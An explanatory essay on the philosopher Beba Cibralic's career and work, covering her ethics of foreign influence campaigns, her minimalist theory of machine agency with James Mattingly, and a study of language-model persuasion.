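# Beba Cibralic: career and work on influence, machine agency and AI persuasion

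## Who is Beba Cibralic, and how did a study of foreign influence lead to AI?

Beba Cibralic is a philosopher who studies how states, people and machines influence what others believe and do. She wrote her doctorate on foreign influence campaigns at Georgetown University in Washington, led work on responsible AI at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and joined RAND, an American policy research nonprofit, in 2024. Most of her writing on influence is about how states influence foreign publics. She has also written with the Georgetown philosopher James Mattingly about whether machines can act, and since 2024 she has worked with researchers who test how language models, the systems behind chatbots, persuade people.

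AI persuasion has made the older subjects practical. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which Cibralic wrote with five others, compared people with o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, at persuading human players to choose one of three policy proposals. The model did better than the human persuaders, clearly so when the persuader could see what the other player knew and wanted. If a machine can do this, a government can use one to help sway a foreign public, and so can a company or a political party. Whether they may do so is a question in the ethics of influence, which philosophers were studying before chatbots could argue.

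Influence is any attempt to change what others believe or do, and it includes persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Persuasion works by communicating with people so that their beliefs or choices change. Coercion works by force or threat; a robbery victim hands over a wallet without changing any belief about who ought to have it. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Suppose a campaign tells voters three true things about a candidate and withholds a fourth that would change their minds. The campaign has not lied, and the voters have reasoned from what they heard. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether withholding the fact counts as exploiting their reasoning. If it does, the same conversation can be both persuasion and manipulation. Ienca (2023), in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation*, writes of "arational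 behavioral influence" through social media, targeted advertising and personalised search. A chatbot that argues is harder to classify because it offers reasons, or things that look like reasons.

### From just war to disinformation

Cibralic completed an undergraduate degree in philosophy and political science at Wellesley College in Massachusetts in 2016, with an honours thesis on the limits of just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when a war is permissible and what soldiers may do in it. Cibralic then completed a master's degree at Peking University in 2018 and, according to Georgetown Law, wrote a thesis there on the moral and legal permissibility of targeted killing. Between the two degrees, Cibralic spent a summer at Justitia, a legal think tank in Copenhagen, working on human rights, free speech and international law.

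Cibralic began writing about Russia in 2018, during a summer at the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney. Her CV from about autumn 2024 lists two 2018 articles for the institute's magazine: "Russia's Disinformation Game in Southeast Asia", with Aaron Connelly, and "Trump-Putin: Beyond Election Meddling", with Daniel Flitton. These were policy pieces, but within about a year, at Georgetown, her questions had become philosophical, as the titles of her conference talks show. In October 2019 she spoke on the "conceptual boundaries" of fake news and on the epistemic foundations of misinformation (what it does to people's claim to know things), and in December on the ethics of influence operations. In February 2020 she drew on the philosophy of language in a talk that treated information campaigns in terms of illocutions, the acts people perform by speaking, such as warning, promising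 or giving an order.

Cibralic worked on disinformation and AI side by side for years, so the first did not simply lead to the second. AI may have come first, through the ethics of war. In May 2019, before any of her talks on fake news, she spoke at Ben Gurion University on the ethics of autonomous weapons, a topic that someone trained in just war theory could reach without studying propaganda. That summer she worked on technology ethics at Georgetown's Ethics Lab. In spring 2020 she was a research assistant to Ben Buchanan on *The New Fire*, a book about AI and national security. She spent that summer as an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank, where, according to CSET, she was part of the CyberAI Project. By July 2021 she and Mattingly were presenting joint work on machine agency, the capacity of a machine to act, which later became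 their book *Machine Agency* (2025). That autumn she taught a Georgetown course on the ethical challenges of AI.

Cibralic's doctoral thesis on state propaganda, *Reframing Foreign Influence: War, Technology, and Words*, was finished in 2022, and the committee's expertise matched it fairly well. David Luban, who chaired the committee, is a professor of law and philosophy at Georgetown. Milton Regan co-directs Georgetown's centre on national security and the law, and John Greco holds a chair in philosophy there. The outside member, Shannon Vallor, holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh. Her expertise fits the "technology" in the title, and Georgetown Law described the thesis, while Cibralic was still writing it, as a study of online influence.

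### Cambridge, Canberra, New York, RAND

Cibralic's link with Cambridge began at the end of her doctorate, in spring 2022, when she was a visiting predoctoral researcher at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI. That summer she held a similar post at Northeastern University in Boston. The Leverhulme Centre made her an associate fellow the same year, and she returned as a visiting scholar in summer 2024. Her degrees are from Wellesley, Peking and Georgetown. She lists no post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which is easy to confuse with the Leverhulme Centre.

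Cibralic had a more limited connection to the Australian National University in Canberra. Georgetown Law announced a 2022 visit to a project on machine intelligence there. The university's Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, describes her as a remote affiliate for that year.

Cibralic worked at JPMorgan Chase from 2022 to 2024 and joined RAND in 2024. Sources differ on her current position. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) and its follow-up of February 2026 list her affiliation as the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge. But the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes her as a RAND researcher on AI governance and a former visitor at Cambridge, and RAND published a paper by her in July 2026. Her own list of posts gives no end date for her associate fellowship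 at Cambridge. RAND is probably her job and Cambridge a looser tie that she kept for academic papers, though none of these sources states this directly.

Those two papers bring together the study of influence and the study of AI. In July 2024, at a summer institute on diverse intelligences at the University of St Andrews, Cibralic and four others presented a project called "Mind Games". It grew into MindGames, a persuasion game that tests whether a persuader relies on an understanding of the other player's mind. Her collaborators came from several disciplines. Jared Moore is a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rasmus Overmark works across philosophy and psychology at St Andrews. Ned Cooper was at the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics when the first paper appeared and at Cornell by the second. In the same period, Cameron Jones moved from the University of California,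 San Diego, to the psychology department at Stony Brook. Nick Haber of Stanford's Graduate School of Education brought the number of authors to six.

The biographies of Cibralic from Georgetown, Canberra, Cambridge and Columbia give dates and topics but don't explain why she turned to AI. As a scholar of propaganda, she may have seen that machines would soon write it, or she may have been influenced by the jobs open to a philosopher in 2022 or the people she met at St Andrews, but these are guesses. Some of her work doesn't fit any of these explanations. With Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown, she argued for climate reparations in *Foreign Policy* in 2020 and for the admission of climate refugees in the *Guardian* in 2022, and in 2023 she published an article on human shields.

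### Ethics inside a bank

At JPMorgan, Cibralic was an executive director in Global Technology. In a large bank, an executive director is a senior employee who ranks below a managing director and does not sit on the board. Cibralic led work on responsible AI, which involves catching and reducing the harm that a company's AI systems might do, while teams designed and deployed those systems. Cibralic describes the work as mapping ethical risks across the development of AI systems, advising on particular uses of data and AI, and establishing good practice.

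Mapping risks across development means looking for what can go wrong at each stage. One team picks the data, another trains a model on it, and a third deploys it to customers or staff, and each step has different risks. Cibralic calls the methods "socio-technical", meaning they cover the people and routines around the software as well as the software itself. For example, a lending model that is accurate on average might still do harm if the staff who use it have no way to question its answers.

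Much of the job was teaching. Cibralic developed the bank's first firm-wide beginners' training in AI ethics in 2023, led courses for new data scientists around the world, and designed workshops on responsible AI that more than 400 people attended. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gives her title as Responsible AI Lead, while MINT describes her as leading the bank's AI ethics team. These accounts list her duties but don't show whether the bank ever changed or dropped a project on her advice.

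In summer 2024, between the bank and RAND, she led a report on AI governance as a contractor for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on digital rights. The report was announced as "Building Blocks in Responsible AI" and due that autumn. Her planned co-author was Miranda Bogen, founding director of CDT's AI Governance Lab. No report under that title is on record as published. Its likely successor is *Principled Practice*, a playbook from the same lab that CDT's *September Newsletter* (2025) presents. Several former heads of responsible-AI teams wrote the playbook, drawing on interviews with people who now do such work. It advises companies to give their experts real power, prioritize incoming work, set up governance structures, and keep track of what is going on across the firm. The subject and the description of the writers both fit, but the newsletter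 does not name the writers, so Cibralic's part in the playbook remains unconfirmed. Also in 2024, she worked on a workshop report on AI agents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Cibralic says most directly how she thinks such work should be done in a chapter on healthcare, written with Rune Nyrup, a philosopher of science then at Cambridge and later at Aarhus University. *Idealism, realism, pragmatism* (Nyrup and Cibralic, 2024) sorts secular writing on AI ethics into three approaches. Idealists set out moral ideals and apply them to concrete problems. Realists try to understand the complicated social facts that give rise to the problems. Pragmatists look for deliberate methods that let people act together now while leaving room for their moral views to improve.

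For example, a hospital might want software to rank patients by urgency. An idealist would first work out what fairness between patients requires, then check the software against it. A realist would want to know who arrives late and why, whose symptoms doctors have tended to record poorly, and what pressure the hospital is under to cut waiting times, because even a fair rule gives skewed results when applied to skewed records. Knowing that doctors and patients will not agree on a theory of fairness in time, a pragmatist would look for a procedure they can all accept, such as a limited trial with a named person who can stop it and a set date for review.

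Nyrup and Cibralic see merit in all of these and argue that pragmatism has had less attention than it deserves. This is easy to believe, since a company such as a bank has to make decisions before moral philosophers settle their debates. Pragmatism's weakness is that a procedure everyone involved accepts may still be a bad one, especially when the people it will harm had no say in it. Pragmatists need some kind of ideal to explain what is wrong with such a procedure, and to distinguish the moral progress they hope for from mere change.

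Cibralic's later work goes beyond procedure. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), a paper for RAND, uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. Agent-neutral reasons hold for everyone. Suffering is bad, for example, so anybody has a reason to reduce it. Agent-relative reasons hold for a person because of a role, a relationship or a commitment, such as a parent's reasons to look after their own child. National leaders have both kinds. They have an obligation to protect their own citizens, and also to prevent grave harm to anyone, which powerful AI might cause. Nagel thought that no amount of reasoning would resolve the tension between the two kinds of reasons.

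Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk limits which strategies are permissible in the first place, and that a leader may trade one national interest against another only among the strategies that remain. She therefore rejects weighing national advantage against danger to the world. Any such view needs a threshold for how much risk is too much. If every course open to a government carries some chance of catastrophe, including holding back while a rival goes ahead, then a limit that forbids all such risk forbids everything. The limit is primarily moral and only secondarily a method, which puts it nearer to idealism than to pragmatism in the terms of her chapter with Nyrup. It also returns to the subject of her dissertation, which was about what a state may do to people who are not its citizens.

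## When is foreign influence wrong, in Cibralic's view?

Liberal democracies let foreigners try to change their citizens' minds. A Russian newspaper can run an editorial on an American election, and Americans can read it. Cibralic's dissertation, *Reframing Foreign Influence*, is about the limits of that permission. For her, foreign influence is anything foreign states, groups or private actors do to influence another state or its people. She looks for a way to guard against the harm some of it does online without giving up liberal norms of free discussion.

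In chapter one, Cibralic sets out a conceptual framework, arguing that foreign influence has several layers and no clean boundary with other kinds of influence. In chapter two, she rejects international law's main models for describing the harm (armed conflict, sovereignty and self-determination) and proposes judging each operation in context by several factors. Chapter three is about politically disruptive speakers who say reliable things, and how individual social media users might respond to them. The dissertation closes with the future of foreign influence and how technology may change its nature and scope.

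In *Influence, War, and Ethics* (2023), Cibralic makes the argument of chapter two at length. The journal volume is dated 2023, but the article came out online in January 2024. She says information-based influence campaigns tend to share one structure, in which an agent in some context uses instruments to target an audience to achieve some end. She refers readers to her book chapter "A Topography of Information-Based Foreign Influence" (2024) for a longer explanation.

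In Russia's 2016 campaign in the United States, the agent was the Russian government, working through its intelligence services, state-funded media, intermediaries and paid social media users. The context was a presidential election, and the audience was the American public. The instruments included hacking the Democratic National Committee's servers, leaking emails through WikiLeaks and a site called DC Leaks, and spreading disinformation on Facebook and Twitter. American intelligence agencies concluded in January 2017 that Russia's end was to weaken public faith in the democratic process and damage Hillary Clinton's electability and potential presidency.

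The parts of the Russian campaign were very different. The emails from the account of John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chair, were authentic. State broadcasters such as RT worked in the open. The trolls of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans. So if every part was wrong, neither falsehood nor secrecy can explain why all of them were.

### Is it a kind of war?

International lawyers generally hold that, under current law, an armed attack that entitles a state to use force in self-defence must cause physical destruction, so a Facebook post does not count as one. Cibralic accepts this and asks whether people should stretch the idea of war to cover influence campaigns anyway, as many do when they talk of "information warfare". That term is already very broad. Catherine Theohary, in a 2020 primer for the US Congress, included the use of true information for strategic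 goals, and even a government's speeches about its own policies could qualify. Cibralic accepts the term during an armed conflict, since armies have long used information alongside weapons, but thinks it is wrong to use it at other times.

Calling foreign influence "war" can make a real war more likely. If a campaign of fake posts counts as an armed attack, the target may respond with military force, though the posts destroyed nothing. If the campaign counts as a war already under way, force is an option from then on. This is Cibralic's best argument, but it shows only that the label is dangerous, not that it is false. Still, the law doesn't classify these campaigns as war, and the danger is a good reason not to start classifying them that way.

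Cibralic also argues that categories can entrench themselves, drawing on the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of "looping kinds", categories that change the world in ways that make them fit it better. Hacking's example was multiple personality disorder. On this account, nobody had it in the eighteenth century, though some people heard voices or believed that a demon possessed them. After the first diagnosis in the late nineteenth century, doctors looked for more cases and found them, and patients began to understand their own minds in the doctors' terms. The category of information warfare could entrench itself in the same way. A government that believes it is in an information war might set up a command to fight it, the command would need a budget and an enemy, and rival governments would respond in kind. The philosopher Seumas Miller noted that by 2023 some writers had concluded that the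 "cognitive domain" was a new domain of operations in war. But the argument applies to any category that institutions take up, including "foreign influence", and Cibralic concludes little more from it than that we should choose labels carefully.

Cibralic objects to calling influence campaigns "warfare" even as a metaphor, as in "the war on drugs", because metaphors shape how people think and this one is too close to its subject to be harmless. Football commentators can talk about attack and defence without anyone mistaking the match for a battle. But many people argue that influence campaigns are literally a form of war, so the metaphor confuses readers and ends up excusing a warlike response that nobody has justified.

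"Warfare" also implies an enemy with a plan. RT, internet trolls and home-grown conspiracy theorists may all repeat the same story without coordinating, because each finds it useful. Grouping them together makes RT, the kind of outlet one would expect from an authoritarian state, look like part of a much more impressive operation. Sometimes there is a plan, as in Operation Infektion, the Soviet effort in the 1980s to blame the United States for AIDS, but Cibralic wants people to prove coordination before they assert it. That requirement is fair, although her own word, "campaign", also suggests a plan.

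### Does it matter that the speaker is foreign?

Influence that isn't war might still violate a state's sovereignty. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not intervene in matters another state has the right to decide freely, such as its political system. To break this rule, the intervention normally has to be coercive. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, thought that election interference on social media wasn't coercive, because it doesn't compel the target state to do anything. A state can also break the rule by usurping a function of another state's government, but Cibralic thinks it would be a radical stretch to say that Russia did so in 2016.

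Governments have not settled the matter. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, Canada, Germany, Norway and Switzerland have all described running elections as an inherently governmental function, but only Switzerland explicitly mentioned disinformation. Some scholars are stricter. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, reported that Nicholas Tsagourias considers disinformation and hack-and-leak operations unlawful because they replace an authentic process of self-determination with an artificial one.

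Cibralic mostly relies on lawyers when discussing sovereignty. Her own arguments address self-determination, a people's right to govern itself, and the law professor Jens David Ohlin's account, which she considers one of the strongest. Ohlin argues in *Election Interference* (2020) that foreign interference attacks democratic values that international law protects under that right. In his view, a democracy decides by deliberating, and the deliberation must belong to its members, so outsiders should not take part in its elections. Russians who posed as Americans violated this limit and put an outsider's will in place of the people's. Had Americans posted the same things, the corruption would have come from within the polity. Ohlin would bar outsiders from participating in elections, make social media platforms more transparent, and punish citizens who solicit foreign interference.

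One legal obstacle is that Americans have a state, while self-determination usually protects peoples without one, such as colonised peoples. Cibralic objects to the idea itself, so her case doesn't depend on this obstacle.

Foreign influence depends on domestic help. If Americans come across a foreign story, find it relevant and pass it on, they are exercising their own agency, and choosing what to argue about is part of governing themselves. Ohlin could reply that the trolls duped them, and that they would not have shared the story had they known who wrote it. Cibralic grants that this is possible but thinks it too weak to show that the trolls undermined self-determination. She doesn't explain why, and the reply seems stronger than she allows. When someone signs a contract after the other party has lied about who they are, we don't usually treat the signature as proof of what the signer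 wanted.

Cibralic also doubts that anyone can separate foreign ideas from domestic ones. An idea might start on Fox News, catch on among foreign actors who see its power, and return to the United States through other platforms. A commentator might form an opinion partly from articles in Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, and it is hard to say when that opinion becomes foreign. *Framing Influence*, a University of Maryland dissertation, offers some support. In the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter, the rhetorical features most strongly associated with foreign influence overlapped substantially with legitimate domestic political speech. But Ohlin can accept all this because his complaint is about who is speaking, and if Russian and American posts read alike, who wrote them may be the only difference between them.

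The most damaging case for Ohlin's account involves no foreigner. When an American right-winger poses online as a liberal Democrat, that can be wrong for much the same reason as when a Russian does it, and self-determination cannot explain why. Cibralic concludes that the Russian posts were wrong because they were deceptive. Evelyn Douek reaches a related view in *The Free Speech Blind Spot*, arguing that singling out foreign speech conflicts with the traditional justifications for free expression and hides more basic questions about how people should behave online.

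Ohlin could still say that the Russian commits two wrongs and the American only one. A stranger who lies to get into a town meeting wrongs the residents by lying, as a neighbour who lied there would, but also by taking part in a decision that belongs to them. American law bans foreign campaign donations and requires agents of foreign governments to register. Cibralic herself calls these laws important, and they apply to people because of their foreign ties, whether or not they lie. Her best reply is that rules for money and paid agents don't carry over to everything people write on the internet. She could add that American elections have large effects on people abroad, who might reasonably want a say, a point that her supervisor, David Luban, raised with her and that she chose not to pursue.

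### Nefariousness, not foreignness

For a replacement Cibralic builds on the lawyer Duncan Hollis. Hollis (2018), in *The Influence of War; The War for Influence*, proposed five criteria for telling influence operations apart, none of which depends on nationality:

- transparency, or whether the state admits that it is behind the operation;
- deception, or whether the information is true;
- purpose, which may be to shift general attitudes or to bring about something specific, such as a vote;
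- scale;
- effects, and above all how far the operation takes away people's agency.

Cibralic focuses on transparency and deception because she considers deception and a lack of transparency morally dubious in themselves, unlike operating at a large scale. She renames the two criteria speaker-identity deception and information quality, which is high when information is true, accurate and not misleading. She also considers other factors, including the good a speaker is trying to do, how severe and invasive any manipulation is, and whether the audience expects anonymity. She prefers to set intentions aside because she finds them too hard to pin down.

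Identity matters because listeners use it to judge reliability. For example, anyone reading about gun control would want to know if the writer lobbies for the National Rifle Association. Anonymity is less of a problem because readers at least know that they don't know who the writer is. It can deceive people on Facebook but may deceive nobody on Reddit, where hiding one's name is normal.

In Part I of her article, Cibralic writes that the focus should be "on deception, not foreignness", and in Part II she explicitly puts the dubious features at the centre. Georgetown's summary of the article likewise presents deception and disinformation as the things to look for. In her introduction she writes that she wants to "de-center" troublesome features such as speaker-identity deception, but this is probably a slip, since everywhere else she moves foreignness out of the centre. The summary would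 still mislead anyone who took it for a pass-or-fail test. Cibralic denies that her factors can settle by themselves whether a campaign is permissible, and she describes two deceptions that she thinks are arguably justified.

In one case, government employees go undercover in violent extremist communities online and use only true information to try to make members question their beliefs. In the other, American officials hide their identities and give Latin American media true information about worrying Chinese activities in the region, knowing people there might disregard it if it came openly from the US government.

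Cibralic then asks whether such officials manipulate their audience. She rejects the view that lying about one's identity is always manipulative, because it would mean that a source who gives a journalist accurate information under a false name manipulates the newspaper's readers. She leans towards saying that such lying is nearly always manipulative but sometimes permissible. In her summary, though, she condemns it only where it undermines someone's capacity to decide. On this narrower view, the undercover employees may not be manipulating anybody, whereas on the broader one they are and need an excuse.

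The Latin American case is harder to defend than Cibralic suggests. She says the United States has a well-deserved bad reputation in the region. If so, people there are right to be suspicious, and officials who hide their identity deprive them of evidence they would sensibly use. Cibralic could answer that the information is true and that journalists can check it, but journalists would probably check it more carefully if they knew who had sent it.

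### True words from a hostile source

The Podesta emails raise the problem discussed in chapter three, in which a disruptive speaker shares reliable information. A voter who saw the emails on Twitter had a reason to share them, since they were authentic and relevant to an election, but also a reason not to, since hackers had stolen them and a foreign government was using them to hurt one candidate. Cibralic's separate paper "The Nefarious Actor Problem" covers disinformation, political speech and online manipulation. Cibralic's CV from about autumn 2024 lists it as under revision for the journal *Social Epistemology*, and it does not appear to have been published since.

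In *Influence, War, and Ethics*, Cibralic mostly favors letting true information circulate. High-quality information worries her less, whatever the motive for sharing it, and she points out that the American government also released true information about Russia and Ukraine for political ends in early 2022. Luban suggested that a democracy may have a threshold past which disagreement becomes dangerous, and that a hostile state could try to push it past that point using only facts. Cibralic answers that the consequences of a piece of information are hard to predict, and that some risk may be worth taking for an environment where people tell the truth.

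Cibralic's test depends heavily on what "not misleading" means. Each of Podesta's emails was genuine, but a reader who sees one party's private correspondence and never the other's may conclude that only one party has something to hide. The emails may therefore fail the test as a campaign even though each one passes it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose account of manipulation Cibralic draws on, also warn that manipulators can control people's decisions with the truth. She would do better to judge the quality of whole campaigns, which her model already describes.

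### Can so many factors guide a decision?

Michael Skerker (2023), of the US Naval Academy, wanted a test simple enough for junior service members. In *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations*, he asks whether a message is deceptive or likely to stir up emotions such as hatred, whether its audience is liable to deception, whether its purpose is just, and whether its side effects are proportionate. People are liable to deception if deceiving them doesn't wrong them. Enemy spies are liable because they have joined a contest in which each side tries to trick the other, and people who violate others' rights may lose their own right to honest treatment. Ordinary civilians have done neither, so deceiving them is presumed immoral.

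Two Cold War operations show how Skerker differs from Cibralic. In the 1960s the CIA printed near-exact copies of East German magazines and slipped in accurate news about the West and unflattering facts about East German officials. In 1964 the Czechoslovak secret service sank genuine Nazi documents in a lake for a television crew to find, partly to turn Western opinion against West Germany. In both cases the content was true and the source was false, so Cibralic's two main factors do not distinguish them. Skerker is inclined to excuse the magazines because the CIA used deception to undo a regime's unjust deception, but he condemns the Czechoslovak operation because it was meant to discredit a just state.

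The argument here therefore depends on purpose, which is in tension with Cibralic's wish to leave intentions aside. She can reply that a purpose need not be anyone's private state of mind. Hollis asks what an operation appears designed to do, and outsiders can often work that out. She could also dispute Skerker's verdict on the documents, which told people the truth about Nazi crimes and led to a longer time limit for prosecuting them.

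Skerker's question about the audience is harder for Cibralic to accommodate, because the answer differs across her own examples. Violent extremists, unlike Latin American newspaper readers, have arguably forfeited their right to honest dealing. Skerker allows rare exceptions for civilians, where officials could justify the deception to the people they deceived. East Germans living under censorship might well have accepted the CIA's reasons, but it is much less clear that Latin Americans with a free press would accept Washington's.

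Skerker and Cibralic also draw opposite conclusions from the difficulty of predicting a message's effects. Skerker points to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which the tsarist secret police forged in 1903 and which people still cite to justify violence against Jews. He concludes that operators should not act in unfamiliar situations without analysts who can forecast the effects, even if their message is accurate. Cibralic treats unpredictability as a reason not to condemn true information. Both can be right if a state that launches an operation has a duty to forecast its effects but a citizen who shares a fact does not.

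Cibralic's factors are meant to help people judge how strongly they can justify a campaign, not to serve as a checklist. They give clear guidance at the extremes. An official has almost no defence for spreading falsehoods under a false name, and telling the truth openly needs little defence. She leaves the cases in between to "some kind of authority" without saying which. Often it will be the government running the campaign, which will rarely judge its own ends to be bad.

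She hopes for a theory of influence, perhaps structured like just war theory. But on the usual view of just war, a government must meet every condition before it may fight. Factors that it can trade off against each other don't constrain it as strictly. Cibralic already holds that lying about who is speaking is dubious in most cases. She could turn this into a presumption that a state should not deceive a foreign public about who is speaking unless it could later defend the deception to that public. This would still leave room for her attention to context.

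## What makes a machine an agent, according to Cibralic and Mattingly?

In Cibralic's model of an influence campaign, the Russian government was the agent in 2016 and its fake Facebook posts were instruments. A government could instead give a program a goal and let it pick the audience, write the posts and change its approach when the first ones fail. The program looks like an instrument, since the government chose the goal. But the trolls who wrote the 2016 posts clearly acted, and the program does much of what they did.

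Cibralic and James Mattingly argue that much simpler machines than this one can meet a central requirement for agency. Their article "Machine agency and representation" appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2024, and their textbook *Machine Agency* followed in February 2025. Cibralic lists herself and Mattingly as co-first authors on both.

### What a thermostat does with a thermometer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers for a long time usually used "agency" to mean exercising the capacity to act intentionally, and some of the recent interest in the subject comes from philosophers who resist that equation. Theories of action also tend to require mental representations, which are states of mind that stand for how things are or how someone wants them to be. For example, a woman who goes to the fridge for milk represents the milk as being there. A common objection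 to machine agency is that machines cannot be agents because they have no mental representations.

In the abstract of their article, Cibralic and Mattingly allow that the requirement may have some merit but call the objection "badly misguided". They think existing accounts of representation demand too much. Their own account keeps only the features we need to explain an action, so a representation does not have to be mental. On this account, representation is whatever a thermostat does with its thermometer. The thermostat is disposed to act as long as the thermometer's reading is outside a given range.

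For example, a householder might set a thermostat to keep a room above 19 degrees. If the thermometer drops to 17, the thermostat switches the heating on until the reading recovers. The reading explains what the thermostat does without reference to a belief or a wish. On the minimalist account, the thermostat therefore represents the temperature, which no machine can do according to the objection.

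Unlike a stone rolling downhill, the thermostat can also get things wrong. If sunlight falls on the thermometer in a cold room, the reading climbs to 23 and the heating stays off. To explain why, we have to mention the reading as well as the room, and it is natural to say that the thermostat has the temperature wrong.

Some philosophers would drop representation altogether. In *Are minimal representations still representations*, Shaun Gallagher argues that even thin notions of representation don't apply to action itself, and prefers to explain action through continuous two-way causation in a self-organising system. Someone could describe the thermostat this way: the room cools the thermometer, which triggers the heating, which warms the room. If that explains everything, Cibralic and Mattingly don't need representation in their account. But the objection they set out to answer, that machines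 can't act because they lack representations, would still fail, since action wouldn't require them.

Cibralic and Mattingly intend their account to support the claim that AI systems act, own their actions and bear responsibility. Almost any machine with a sensor and a feedback loop would meet the representation requirement, including cruise control and a program that keeps trying to book a flight until it receives a confirmation. But representation is only one requirement, so a thermostat that meets it is an agent only if it also meets any others. Most of the disagreement is about those other requirements.

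### Agency without a mind

*Machine Agency* is a 192-page textbook for students with or without a background in philosophy. Mattingly and Cibralic begin by asking what agency is, how it differs from mindedness, consciousness and intelligence, and whether we can attribute it to certain machines. Early chapters cover myths about machine agents and debates about machine minds. The fifth chapter, "A Minimalist Theory of Machine Agency", comes before chapters on implementing agency in computers, on biology and brains, and on information, communication and control. The book ends with responsibility and moral status.

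A thermostat solves no problem beyond its one task, so it is barely intelligent. We have no reason to think it feels anything, and few people would say it has a mind. If it acts at all, then acting doesn't require intelligence, feeling or a mind. A machine can also be intelligent but act very little. A chatbot that advises a human hacker is much more intelligent than a thermostat, but it affects the world only through what the hacker chooses to do. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) therefore rate such a chatbot low on direct action in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, the CSET report on AI agents that Cibralic worked on.

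The separation matters for moral status, meaning whether others can wrong a thing. Many philosophers base moral status on the capacity to suffer. If they are right, and if a machine can act without feeling anything, calling it an agent gives us no reason to think that switching it off would harm it. Someone could therefore accept the minimalist theory and remain undecided about whether machines have welfare. This makes the theory easier to accept, but it also means that a machine's agency settles less about its moral status than people often expect. Cibralic has been interested in the social side of this question since at least 2020, when she and JJ Lang published the essay "Why do we get sad when robots die?"

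### Should we ask more of an agent?

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set a much higher standard and argue that language models don't meet it. They say an agent must be an individual that produces and sustains itself through its own activity, as a living cell does. It must also generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They think language models only partly fail this last condition. The thermostat clearly fails the first two, since a factory made it and a householder chose the range.

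Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency. They deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because the systems work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". That description fits a simple device such as a thermostat better than it fits the AI agents of late 2026, which make plans and revise the ones that fail. But users and developers still supply most of an AI agent's goals, so the concern about where the goals come from remains.

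A minimalist can answer that people act on other people's goals all the time. A soldier who follows an order didn't choose its aim, but he acts, and we may blame him for what he does. So the origin of a goal doesn't by itself determine whether someone acts. The comparison doesn't show that a thermostat has anything like a soldier's freedom, because, unlike a thermostat, a soldier can refuse.

Nicholas Shea's demand is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how an agent's goals fit together. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, which he summarised in April 2026, Shea contrasts two ways of crediting a system with goals. Instrumentalists say a system represents a goal if its behaviour fits the right pattern. Only fairly coherent behaviour fits such a pattern, so they don't need a separate requirement for coherence. Realists do need one, because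 they look for actual representations inside the system, and a system might contain many that work against each other. Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. Unless the guest weighs the two in a fairly stable way, each choice can undo the last.

Cibralic and Mattingly's thermostat has a real internal part, the thermometer, so Shea's point applies to it, though it has only one goal and so nothing to reconcile. Suppose the house also had an air conditioner with its own thermostat, and the heating ran below 22 degrees while the cooling ran above 20. At 21 degrees both would run, using energy to keep the temperature where it is. Each device represents the temperature by the minimalist standard, but the two work against each other, and it would be odd to call them one agent trying to keep the house comfortable. An AI assistant could fail in the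 same way if it booked a cheap flight in the morning and paid to cancel it in the afternoon for the sake of comfort.

A minimalist could reply that the house contains two simple agents in conflict. That seems right, but the theory then needs a way to count agents, and having representations doesn't provide one. Shea thinks systems become more agentive as they become more coherent, and that coherence matters more as their ways of choosing what to do become more complex. So he need not deny that a thermostat is a very simple agent.

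This suggests a minimalist's strongest reply, which is to set a low threshold for agency and treat most of the critics' demands as ways in which agents above it differ. An ant probably doesn't reflect on its reasons or plan for next year, but we would still say that it does things. A threshold high enough to exclude every machine might exclude the ant as well. This reply doesn't refute Barandiaran and Almendros, whose conditions come from thinking about living things and would let the ant in. But they would still need to explain why something must sustain itself before it can act.

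The drawback of this reply is that if a thermostat counts as an agent, we learn almost nothing about an AI system by calling it one. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung instead describes each system by a profile of its goal-directedness, its autonomy, and its abilities to affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. A thermostat affects the world directly but has little else on that list. Anyone deciding how closely to supervise a machine would learn much more from its profile than from the word "agent".

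Toner and colleagues take a similar approach in the CSET report. They decline to draw a line between agents and other systems, and say that a system is more "agentic" the more complex its goals and environment are, the more it plans and adapts independently, and the more directly it acts. A program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II is therefore more agentic than one that plays several Atari games, which in turn is more agentic than a 1990s chess engine. In a note, they add that philosophers often look for a clean line, and often treat "representational capacities" as an important part of it. Cibralic and Mattingly join this debate in their article. The two approaches are compatible, since one can hold that agency has a minimum requirement and still care mostly about how agentic a system is.

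### Does the word let companies off?

Other critics are more concerned with the effects of using the word "agent" than with what machines lack. *Artificial agency and the game of semantic extension* is about the habit of stretching words such as "autonomous", "intelligent" and "moral" to cover machines. Writers often put these words in inverted commas to signal their discomfort, and critics reply by insisting on the literal meaning. Cibralic and Mattingly avoid part of this dispute by giving "representation" a precise, minimal definition, but readers may not remember it. For example, a customer who hears that a bank's "agent" refused a loan is unlikely to think of something as simple as a thermostat.

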